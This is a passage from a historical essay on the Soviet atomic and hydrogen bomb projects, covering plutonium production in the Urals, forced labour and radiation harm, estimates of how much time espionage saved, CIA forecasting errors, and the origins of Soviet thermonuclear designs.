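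The historian Michael Gordin also argues that knowing about the plutonium route weakened the ore monopoly. A state that takes this route can start with unseparated uranium, which is still useful afterwards. Medvedev writes that the uranium-235 share fell only from 0.71% to 0.69% in the reactor, so the separation plant could use the same uranium as raw material for uranium bombs. Soviet physicists had learned of plutonium's potential from stolen reports, so espionage helped with the ore problem, but only indirectly.

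### From the Moscow reactor to the Urals

A reactor needs extremely pure materials, because small amounts of some impurities absorb enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The Moscow factory that made the graphite had to change its method and replace all its equipment. A former munitions plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, made the uranium metal. The leading German expert, Nikolaus Riehl, set up production there.

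Riehl had been chief scientist of the company that owned the Oranienburg factory. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms invited him to Berlin for a few days, but he did not return home for ten years. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, British intelligence reported that June that Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who had worked with him on uranium metal.

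Soviet specialists have claimed that they solved the problem of making uranium metal in six months in 1946, while the Americans had needed 23. This comparison overstates the Soviet achievement, because Riehl's team had done the work before, its first equipment came from Germany, and aircraft flew in its calcium from a German factory for nearly a year. After the test, Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

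On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started the experimental reactor, F-1, with 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. Beria came to watch and asked how he could be sure it was working. F-1 was far too weak to make the plutonium for a bomb, but the physicists used it to test their materials and settle the dimensions of the much larger reactor they were already designing.

The engineer Nikolai Dollezhal had started on that design in March 1946. The site was near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, in a new closed city called Chelyabinsk-40. The reactor, known as A, was a large block of graphite with 1,124 upright aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held some 40,000 small uranium cylinders, each in a thin aluminium case, and water flowed past them to carry off the heat. When the uranium had been in the reactor long enough, workers could drop the cylinders out of the bottom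 of the tubes into a basin of water, where the most intense radioactivity died away over several weeks.

Reactor A reached its planned power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. A reactor of this type makes somewhat less than a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, so at full power it would have produced enough for a bomb in little more than two months. The plutonium core was not ready until August 1949.

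The reactor itself was one reason. Its aluminium tubes corroded and leaked water into the graphite, which had to stay dry. Hardly anyone had experience of how aluminium behaved under such prolonged heat and radiation. After a series of breakdowns, the managers shut the reactor down on 20 January 1949.

The safe option was to drop all the uranium into the basin and send it on for processing, but this would have damaged many of the cylinders, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Nobody knew for certain whether the first load already contained enough plutonium for a bomb. Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials chose to save the uranium. Workers pulled the 39,000 cylinders up into the reactor hall and sorted them by hand to find the reusable ones, which took 39 days. Yefim Slavsky, the chief engineer, later wrote that all the men at the plant took part, along with thousands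 of prisoners. Kurchatov examined cylinders himself and received a serious dose of radiation.

The reactor restarted at the end of March 1949. Shamberg and Medvedev both indicate that it had been shut down for about two months. Holloway mentions a year-long shutdown in his interview, but that is hard to fit between the reactor's start in June 1948 and a finished core in August 1949.

### Getting the plutonium out

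The separation plant, called B, stood next to the reactor. Workers there dissolved the uranium cylinders in acid. They removed first the fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split nuclei, and then the uranium, until they had a concentrated solution of plutonium. For every tonne of uranium they used more than 11 tonnes of nitric acid, 11 tonnes of sodium acetate and 2,000 tonnes of cooling water. Khlopin's institute had worked out this process before large amounts of plutonium were available to test it on. The American plant at Hanford used different chemistry, based on bismuth phosphate.

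Plant B began work at the end of 1948. On 26 February 1949 it delivered its first product to a third plant, V, where metallurgists turned it into metal. The government's revised plan had set 1 March as the date for the finished bomb, so the plutonium came too late to meet it, even if everything else had been ready. The Americans thought the Soviet Union was astonishingly fast, but the project was about two years behind Kurchatov's original target of 1947.

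On 14 April, Plant V sent Kurchatov an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal. At the beginning of August the plant completed the two hemispheres for the core, and the bomb exploded on the 29th. So by the end, the timing of the test depended on the plants in the Urals.

### Six hundred thousand people

The Special Committee Stalin set up in August 1945 had nine members, and only two of them, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. A new agency, the First Chief Directorate, managed the mines and plants. Kapitsa soon complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa lost his seat in December 1945.

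In May 1945, before Hiroshima, Kurchatov and Beria asked for about 400 more people for the laboratory. By 1951 more than 600,000 worked for the project, according to official figures that Holloway gave the Nuclear Museum. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants for plutonium and enriched uranium. Holloway's figure for this last group combines the laboratory and the plants, so the bomb's designers must have been a very small share of the total.

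Many of these people were forced to work. The first 10,000 prisoners arrived at Chelyabinsk-40 in July 1946, and there were more than 20,000 by the end of 1947. In 1948 about 45,000 prisoners, soldiers and other builders worked there. Many of the soldiers had been prisoners of war in Germany, and the Soviet authorities sent them to the site instead of letting them go home. The Central Asian mines used convicts and deported Crimean Tatars. Medvedev estimates that nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were working in the Czechoslovak and East German mines in 1948.

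Even prisoners who finished their sentences were not always released. Medvedev cites a December 1948 order that sent 2,000 freed prisoners from the weapons centre at Sarov to a special camp in the Far East, because they knew where the centre was.

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Any total in roubles would understate what the project cost, because much of the labour was forced and much of the early equipment was booty from Germany. Yet the historian Kate Brown finds that managers at the plutonium plants saved money on training, safety and radiation monitoring, and that accidents began on the first day. Security officers made workers memorise complicated plans and kept them ignorant of the dangers of the substances they handled.

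Until 1953 the average worker at the complex received an external dose of around 200 milligray a year or more, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. That is about ten times the annual limit that most countries now set for radiation workers. Doses at the separation plant were even higher, with a 1951 average equivalent to more than 1,100 milligray, according to Medvedev. Over their careers, workers accumulated higher average external doses than the Japanese bomb survivors in the main long-term study, and much higher doses than workers at Hanford, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*.

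Doctors diagnosed 2,089 workers with radiation sickness while the complex was starting plutonium production. The count excludes prisoners and soldiers, who had no dosimeters. The separation plant also dumped liquid waste into the Techa river, and people downstream kept drinking the water because the authorities would not tell them what was in it. About 8,000 villagers were not resettled until 1955.

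### What the builders got from spies and from a book

Stolen documents did help with the plants. Besides the bomb design, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* lists useful intelligence on graphite and heavy-water reactors, uranium metal, heavy water and uranium separation. It is often hard to tell how much a given document contributed. At Elektrostal, for example, a Soviet scientist advised Riehl to make the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of uranium oxide. The scientist did not say where the idea came from, and Riehl assumed spies had supplied it. Others say a Moscow institute had already tested the method in 1944.

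The builders also had a useful published source. The Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, came out in August 1945 and confirmed that reactors could make plutonium on an industrial scale. Soviet translators soon put it into Russian.

The book also contained practical hints. Riehl's team had been purifying uranium by repeated crystallisation, which was slow. Riehl read in the Russian translation that the Americans used ether, which dissolves uranium compounds and leaves most impurities behind. Two of his colleagues quickly worked out how to do it, bought the equipment from a ceramics factory in Germany and had the process ready by June 1946. Their experience with uranium allowed them to turn the book's idea into a working plant within months.

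American censors gave the Soviets another hint when they cut a sentence from the Smyth Report. The sentence was about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb so many neutrons that they can shut down a reactor after it has started. This problem had alarmed the operators at Hanford. The sentence was in the report's first edition but not in the version that Princeton University Press published. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton version, yet their book includes the sentence word for word. Wellerstein pointed this out in a post that the blogger voiks republished in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*. The translators must have compared the two editions, and they would have seen from the deletion that the Americans considered the sentence important.

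Even with the help of the spies and the Smyth Report, the Soviet builders had to deal with corroding tubes, work out the chemistry of Plant B and search at length for ore. The diffusion plant for uranium-235 shows most clearly how little a plan can be worth without the industry to carry it out. Moscow had stolen plans of the Oak Ridge plant, and German specialists worked on the porous barriers, but the plant that the Soviet government decided to build in March 1946 produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The plutonium project had priority for resources, so the delay is imperfect evidence of what the stolen plans were worth. Holloway believes that the first Soviet bomb would have been a simple gun design if the enriched uranium had been ready sooner.

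## How many years espionage saved

Estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet Union range from nothing to about three years. They all compare the real test with an imagined history without Soviet spies, in which only the stolen information is missing. The Americans still bomb Hiroshima in that history, so Soviet physicists still know that an atomic bomb works. They can still read the Smyth Report, and the Red Army still captures the German uranium.

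### Officials, participants and historians

In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early public estimate when he told a magazine that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), Dean added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it. This explains why Dean was worried about Fuchs, but not how he arrived at his estimate.

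In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (April 1951), the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that four people had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The United States had built three uranium separation plants, each using a different process, before it found that diffusion was far better than the other two. The staff argued that the Soviets could avoid many of these false leads because Fuchs knew the diffusion process. They also thought that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945, the American programme would by then have been at least 18 months further ahead than it was in 1951.

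Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had worked with Fuchs at Los Alamos, told the FBI in 1950 that he thought Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of research to ignore.

Much of this argument, though sensible, has little to do with the 1949 test. The Soviet diffusion plant made no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so choosing the right process for it could not have brought forward a plutonium bomb. One of the four people was Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test. The committee's staff conceded that he might not have spied before then. They counted him because the Soviets now had everything he knew, but that was a concern for future bombs and cannot explain the first. They also left out Hall, whose name was still secret.

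Neither Dean nor the committee's staff had access to the Soviet project's records. They could see what the spies had taken but had no good way to tell which task had delayed the test.

Khariton was much better placed to judge, since he had led the design work and read the stolen reports. According to Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Khariton said in about 1993, aged 89, that the American plans had brought the test forward by "two or three years". He had reason to give a low figure. He was angry with former KGB officers who boasted that spies were also responsible for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and in *The Khariton version* he and Smirnov rejected the claim that intelligence rather than physicists had produced the first Soviet bomb. His estimate also relied on memories more than forty years old, and he knew more about the bomb's design than about the plutonium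 plants.

Holloway's estimate is close to Khariton's. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) he wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He pointed to the project's strong physicists and radiochemists and to their progress before the war. This is good evidence that they would have succeeded within a few years, but it isn't precise enough to establish 1951 or 1952. Those dates rest on Holloway's judgement as a scholar who had studied the Soviet project in depth.

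The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) also puts the time saved at about two years, "according to some estimates", but adds no further evidence for that figure.

### The later of two dates

Final assembly of the Soviet bomb took only a few weeks. Without it, the formula for a project's finishing time becomes simpler:

test date = the later of (design ready, plutonium ready)

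Khariton's designers had finished testing the other parts of the bomb by about the middle of 1949, and the plutonium core was ready that August. The table compares this with two imagined histories without spies. In the first, Soviet designers solve implosion quickly, and in the second, they take much longer and the plutonium is also late.

| | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test | Time saved by spying |
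|---|---|---|---|---|
| With spies (approximate real dates) | June 1949 | August 1949 | August 1949 | – |
| No spies, quick designers | October 1949 | August 1949 | October 1949 | 2 months |
| No spies, slow designers | August 1951 | August 1950 | August 1951 | 24 months |

If the designers were quick, the spies saved them four months of work, but the test came only two months sooner because the plutonium was not ready when the design was finished. If they were slow, the spies saved 26 months on the design and 12 on the plutonium. The two jobs went on at the same time, so these savings do not add up to 38 months. Without the spies, slow designers would have finished after the plutonium was ready, so the plutonium delay would not have affected the test date.

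The time saved therefore depends mostly on how long Soviet designers would have needed to discover implosion and make it work. Spying probably made less difference to when they had plutonium. Kurchatov learned about plutonium from stolen reports starting in late 1942, and would otherwise have learned about it from the Smyth Report in August 1945. But in between he had only a small laboratory and hardly any uranium, and construction of the big plants didn't begin until after the war.

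Metallurgy is the most likely exception. According to The New York Review of Books, the spies' reports on plutonium metal and gallium must have saved months of trial and error. Shaping the metal was one of the last jobs before the test, and the rest of the bomb was ready by then, so a three-month delay at that stage would probably have pushed the test back by about as long.

### Gordin's doubts about any saving

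In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check, recheck and adapt the stolen data, which may not have been quicker than doing the work from scratch. He has no doubt that the data removed a lot of uncertainty.

Khariton's account supports part of this. He told Higgins that his team had sketches of the American bomb but not all the calculations, so they had to repeat the American work to make sure nobody was deceiving them. They had also been working on their own bomb in 1945 and were reluctant to drop it.

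Kapitsa thought that copying might be slower than finding a Soviet method, though nothing that happened later suggests that his colleagues had a faster route to a first bomb. In November 1945, when the project had hardly begun, he complained to Stalin that the Soviets were trying everything the Americans had done, and that the American way was "very long and expensive". If a quicker way existed, the stolen design might have slowed the project by distracting scientists from it.

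But checking one arrangement of explosives is usually easier than finding it among many that do not work. Gordin could reply that fear made Soviet scientists check far more than they needed to. Even so, they did most of this checking while the plants in the Urals were unfinished, so it took up the designers' time without necessarily delaying the test.

The uncertainty that Gordin mentions can also cost time. Suppose that, without a blueprint, the designers are equally likely to finish a year before the plutonium or a year after it. On average they finish at the same time as the plutonium, so a blueprint seems to save nothing. But if they finish early, they have to wait for the plutonium, and if they finish late, the test slips by a year:

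average delay = ½ × 0 months + ½ × 12 months = 6 months

A blueprint that guarantees a design on time would save six months on average. Removing the risk of delay from one task shortens, on average, any project that has to wait for the slower of two tasks, because finishing one early cannot make up for a delay in the other. The stolen design also made a failed first test less likely, and a failure would have delayed the Soviets while they made another plutonium core.

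Gordin is right that the amount of copied work is a poor measure of the time saved, but his argument does not show that the saving was close to zero.

### The Soviet design of 1951

On 24 September 1951, almost 25 months after its first test, the Soviet Union tested an improved plutonium bomb with redesigned explosive lenses. Its estimated force was about 38,000 tons of TNT, compared with 22,000 for the first bomb, which copied the American design. Khariton told Higgins that the improved bomb was the Soviets' own design, much smaller than the American bomb and twice as powerful.

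If the first bomb of the Soviets' own design was ready in September 1951, the stolen design may have saved two years, but that date alone may not show how much time espionage saved overall.

However, the Soviet designers of the 1951 bomb also benefited from stolen knowledge. By then they had built and tested the American design and learned how to cast lenses and handle plutonium. A team that had never seen the American drawings would have had to work all this out itself, and might not have finished its bomb until well after 1951.

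An independent first bomb could have come sooner. The designers spent much of the late 1940s on the copy, which left them less time for their own ideas. They were also trying to make a better bomb than the American one. A first bomb only had to explode, so they might have accepted something heavy and inefficient.

A plutonium shortage may also have delayed the second test. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between the two tests. That is hard to reconcile with the reactor's planned power, at which it would have made enough plutonium for a bomb every two or three months. The reactor had broken down repeatedly before, but for Khariton to be right, it would have had to perform very badly for another two years. If he was right, the redesigned bomb might have been ready some time before September 1951.

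The 1951 test makes a saving of around two years plausible, but it can't show whether the true figure was one year or three.

### The British bomb of 1952

Britain is a useful comparison because it had much of the same knowledge without having to steal it. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs and William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb. An American law of 1946 ended most of the cooperation, but these scientists kept the knowledge they had gained.

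The British government decided to build a bomb in January 1947, and Penney's team tested it off the coast of Australia five years and nine months later, on 3 October 1952. The Soviet Union took four years from the decree that put Beria in charge to its first test.

Another way to compare the projects is to start from each country's first reactor. At that point, the country had shown it could run a chain reaction but still had to build the plants for a bomb.

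| Country | First chain reaction | First bomb test | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | July 1945 | 31 |
| Soviet Union | December 1946 | August 1949 | 32 |
| Britain | August 1947 | October 1952 | 62 |

Britain's main problem was producing plutonium. Its first production reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started up in October 1950, and the plutonium for the test was ready only in the late summer of 1952. Britain was short of money and materials after the war, and its government gave the bomb much less of both than Stalin did. Penney's experience allowed his team to prepare a design in the meantime, but it could not speed up plutonium production.

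Britain had comparable knowledge but took almost twice as long as the Soviet Union to get from its first reactor to a bomb, which suggests that the stolen design alone does not explain the Soviet bomb. This does not show that the design was worthless to the Soviets, because they had plutonium three years before Britain did. Lacking a design could have delayed them in August 1949, but it would not yet have delayed Britain, which was still waiting for plutonium.

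The Soviets took about as long as the Americans to get from reactor to bomb, even though Soviet engineers had a blueprint and the Americans did not. One possible explanation is that plutonium production set the pace of both projects. Another is that the Soviets' weaker industry would have made them much slower, but espionage made up for it. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

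### Why Washington expected the bomb later

American policymakers, officers and scientists had worried since 1945 about how soon another country would have the bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The CIA made the official forecasts. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows them from year to year:

- **October 1946.** The Soviets will have a bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953.
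- **December 1947.** A bomb before 1953 is doubtful, and one before 1951 is almost impossible.
- **July 1948.** The earliest possible date is mid-1950, and the most probable is mid-1953.
- **24 August 1949.** The dates are the same as in 1948. The Soviets test their bomb five days later.

The Soviet bomb came almost four years before the "most probable" date in the forecasts. Espionage doesn't explain the whole gap, because the forecasts had other mistakes in them.

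The analysts' biggest mistake was about uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which seemed to show that the Soviet Union had very little usable ore. They also thought that Western control of the richest mines and limits on equipment exports were holding the project back. In a 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA admitted that it had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could make but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

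Better evidence had been available since the winter of 1946–47, when an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was producing very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the plant was sending 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. Metallurgists could use such calcium to make uranium metal, and so much of it had no other obvious use. Shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of it leaving for Riehl's factory at Elektrostal.

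CIA analysts calculated that this was enough calcium to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they wrote that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors. But they did not believe the Soviets had enough uranium for such a programme, so they trusted the old surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

The analysts estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains roughly twice as much metal as the first two Soviet reactors needed to start. That might have been too little for the programme the analysts imagined, but it was ample for a first bomb, and they should have been more worried by it.

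The analysts then based their estimate of the Soviet schedule on the American one. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at best reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, with one small reactor running. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts put the earliest possible Soviet test in January 1950.

The American timetable would have predicted the first Soviet test to within a month. Steury considers the American experience a poor guide to the Soviet project, because it left out everything the Soviets had gained from spies, publications, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. But the Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test, and the Soviets took about as long. Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, about six months before the date of the CIA's forecast. Adding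 31 months gives July 1949, one month before the Soviet test. With the right starting date, the analysts could have made an accurate forecast without knowing about the espionage.

They would have been partly lucky, since the advantages Steury lists may have offset Soviet industry's disadvantages. Still, the example shows that the surprise in Washington is a bad measure of how much espionage contributed.

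The CIA also underestimated the spies. Steury notes that in July 1950, six months after Fuchs confessed, its analysts still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Before the test, analysts had argued that help from spies or German scientists would not matter without rich ore. The British Joint Intelligence Committee also based its forecast mainly on uranium, but its predicted date, January 1951, was closer than the CIA's.

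Few people seem to have looked hard at when the Soviets would get the bomb. The CIA office responsible produced about 80 formal estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Events in Berlin and Italy seemed more urgent. After the Soviet test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", which he blamed on the reliance on old geology. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued that the forecast had been wrong by only a few months, as the National Security Archive recounts. He could say this only by using mid-1950, which his agency had called the earliest remotely possible date.

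Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), summarising Gordin's book, credits the Air Force as the only institution to get the date right and describes Groves as too sceptical of Soviet engineers. The Air Force's record is less clear, because its intelligence branch agreed to the CIA's forecast of mid-1953.

### A range of one to three years

The most useful starting point for an estimate is the date when Soviet designers would have begun serious work on implosion without spies. The Smyth Report did not mention implosion, so they would probably have planned a plutonium gun first, as the Americans did. Soviet physicists were well placed to notice that stray neutrons would spoil a plutonium gun, since Flerov and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. But they needed reactor-made plutonium to measure,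 and in 1947 their only source was Kurchatov's small experimental reactor. A reasonable guess is that they would have switched to implosion at the end of 1947.

Soviet designers took about 26 months to copy the stolen design, from the spring of 1947, when their laboratories opened, to the middle of 1949. If they had started inventing their own design at the end of 1947 and taken just as long, they would have finished around March 1950, and the spies would have saved them seven months. If inventing it had taken 50% longer than copying, they would have finished around April 1951, a saving of 20 months. If it had taken twice as long, they would have finished around May 1952, a saving of 33 months.

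Espionage probably saved the Soviet bomb project at least a year. Khariton's bureau missed its deadlines in 1948 even though it had the American design, and it is unlikely to have worked faster without it. The main argument for a smaller saving is that Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb about a year after giving up the plutonium gun. At that speed, Soviet designers would have finished before their plutonium arrived. But Los Alamos had an extraordinary group of scientists and had already done some work on implosion when it gave up the gun.

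Espionage is also unlikely to have saved much more than three years, because the Soviets could have built a gun bomb instead. They hardly needed a stolen design for that, but they needed enough enriched uranium from their diffusion plant. The plant had only just begun production in 1951, and stolen plans may have helped the Soviets build it, so 1952 is a more realistic date for such a bomb than 1951. If the implosion work had gone badly, they would probably have put more effort into uranium.

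The best estimate is that espionage brought the first Soviet test forward by one to three years, most likely by about two.

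## The hydrogen bomb: stolen ideas that did not work

In 1949 the Soviets copied a bomb that had already worked. Their spies also reported on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. The Americans did not find a workable design until 1951, a year after Fuchs confessed, so he could only have passed on their unfinished work.

### The classical Super

A hydrogen bomb uses fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The main fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus. Pure deuterium has to reach many hundreds of millions of degrees before it fuses, and even an atomic bomb is not hot enough. Tritium, the form with two neutrons, fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature, but it is very expensive because reactors have to make it.

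From 1942 the physicist Edward Teller promoted a scheme later known as the classical Super. A gun-type uranium bomb would ignite a small chamber of deuterium and tritium, which would ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium. The fusion was supposed to spread along the cylinder by its own heat. If this had worked, designers could have made the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more deuterium.

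American physicists did not check the scheme thoroughly until 1950, after President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that it needed far more tritium than Teller had assumed. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for roughly a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then calculated that, even with enough tritium to start the fusion, it would probably die out because the deuterium would lose heat faster than the fusion produced it.

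Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret 1952 history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong." Hirsch and Mathews (1990) got the history partly declassified and published it in *The H-Bomb*. Bethe told them that the calculations showing these errors could have been done earlier, since the data were available. But nobody had done them in 1946, so a spy could not have warned Moscow that the scheme would fail.

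### What Fuchs passed on

In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos, where Teller and others reviewed the wartime work on the Super. He left the laboratory that June. According to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, Soviet intelligence had already obtained a fairly specific description of the scheme in September 1945, with figures on how readily deuterium and tritium react. Fuchs sent more information from Britain in 1947 and a detailed report in the spring of 1948. He later told British officials that he had given the Soviets a confused picture, and the Americans' own picture was confused too.

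The 1948 report did contain one very good idea. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had applied for a patent on a better way to ignite the Super. Intense radiation from an exploding atomic bomb, mostly X-rays, would heat a container of deuterium and tritium outside the uranium, and the heated container would squeeze the fuel. A surrounding casing would keep the radiation in. Every modern hydrogen bomb relies on a version of this method, called radiation implosion. Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later confirmed that Fuchs had passed the idea on, according to a letter in Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*.

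In the patent, however, radiation implosion was only an igniter for a bomb that could not work. Yakov Zeldovich, the theorist in charge of the Soviet work on the Super, read the report in 1948 and did not see another use for the idea. The Americans took five years to see one, even though they had the patent as well as von Neumann and Teller.

In 1952 Bethe and Teller argued about how much Fuchs had given away. Bethe thought Fuchs's information was useless or misleading, because the successful design was almost the opposite of the Super. Teller thought the new design was a fairly small change from ideas Fuchs had known. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that both men had a political stake in the answer. Teller's view implied that the Soviets might be ahead and that opponents of the hydrogen bomb such as Oppenheimer had wasted the American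 lead, while Bethe's implied that Oppenheimer had been sensible to oppose a scheme that didn't work.

### The Tube and the Layer Cake

Zeldovich's group began studying the Super in June 1946 and called their version the Tube. It was a small project, since Zeldovich was busy with the atomic bomb. In 1948 the Americans were doing little more than theoretical studies, but Fuchs's report that year was so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort. They set up a second team under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

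Within a few months Sakharov had invented a different bomb, the Layer Cake. Alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel surround a core of enriched uranium, and ordinary explosives squeeze the whole sphere. The core explodes and sets off fusion in the fuel, and the fusion releases fast neutrons that split more uranium in the neighbouring layers. Sakharov's colleague Vitaly Ginzburg proposed lithium deuteride as the fuel. It is a solid, so it doesn't need refrigeration, and neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium during the explosion.

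Teller had proposed a similar layered bomb in August 1946 and the same fuel a year later, both times after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian and Sakharov biographer Gennady Gorelik sees no serious reason to doubt that the Layer Cake was an original Soviet design.

Soviet secrecy kept Tamm's team from getting much out of the stolen material. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the intelligence figures on deuterium and tritium. Beria's side refused, but on 27 April it sent Tamm the figures without saying where they came from. Soviet intelligence had obtained such data three and a half years earlier, but the team that most needed the figures received them twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones.

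The Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake on 12 August 1953. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, some twenty times the Nagasaki bomb, and about 80% of the energy came from fission. American experts have often dismissed it as not a true hydrogen bomb, because its power could not be increased indefinitely. Ordinary explosives are too weak to squeeze a much larger sphere properly. Soviet designers spent two years on a version they expected to reach 1.8 million tons, but they never tested it because they had found a better design.

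The Tube never led to a bomb. By January 1954 Zeldovich's group had spent more than seven years on it, and he and Sakharov agreed that it was a dead end. The Soviets had taken on the errors in the scheme they stole, much as anyone who stole an AI model would also get any flaws its developer had missed.

### The two-stage bomb

In January 1951 Ulam thought of using one atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel. Teller then proposed using the bomb's radiation to do the compressing. The atomic bomb explodes at one end of a heavy casing, and its radiation fills the casing and compresses the fuel at the other end far more than ordinary explosives could. Highly compressed fuel loses its heat more slowly, so the fusion can keep going. The Soviets reached the same design in the spring of 1954. They called it the Third Idea, the first two being Sakharov's layers and Ginzburg's fuel.

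| | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test with fusion fuel | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| Two-stage idea | Early 1951 | Spring 1954 | About 3 years |
| First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | 21 May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | None (Soviets first by 6 months) |

The first American two-stage device, Mike, yielded about ten megatons, but it weighed about 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant for its liquid deuterium. The Soviet bomb of 1955 used lithium deuteride and fitted into an aircraft. It yielded 1.6 megatons after its designers had halved its power.

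Both countries took a little over a year and a half to get from the idea to a test. Almost all of the 37-month American lead came from having the idea first. A spy who copied Ulam and Teller's report in March 1951 might therefore have saved the Soviet Union perhaps two or three years, if the materials had been ready. Fuchs's report on the 1946 work clearly did not save that much time.

### Where the Third Idea came from

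Hirsch and Mathews, whose article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in December 2025, argued that the Americans had given the idea away by testing it. In compressed fuel, neutrons are packed so densely that heavy nuclei absorb many in quick succession and turn into unusual elements. Scientists discovered two such elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could have inferred from such debris that the fuel had been compressed. He also said the British had learned the principle this way, from samples of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans shared with them.

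The article dates from 1990, before the Soviet archives opened, and a Soviet document has since made this explanation much less likely. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) reported that the first comprehensive Soviet study of American fallout took place between March and June 1954. Before then, Soviet scientists had detected only faint traces of Mike, in March 1953, with about a hundredth of the radioactivity they thought they needed for a thorough isotope analysis. In 1954 they were still trying to find out whether the American bombs used fusion and what they were made of. The substances they looked for could reveal fusion, but not how strongly the fuel had been compressed.

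Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, and Danny Stillman claimed in their book *The Nuclear Express* that a later spy at Los Alamos supplied the idea. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, also suspected spies, because the Soviets had moved so fast. Holloway said only that it "remains unclear" how they hit on the idea, as quoted in The Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009).

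Speed alone is weak evidence of spying, since the Soviet atomic test in 1949 had also surprised Americans, largely because their own forecasts were bad. Still, Lev Feoktistov, who worked with Zeldovich, thought the idea had appeared too suddenly to be entirely Soviet. He said no drawings or accurate data had come from outside, but that a hint of a few words would have been enough for Sakharov and Zeldovich. Nobody has produced a document that records such a hint.

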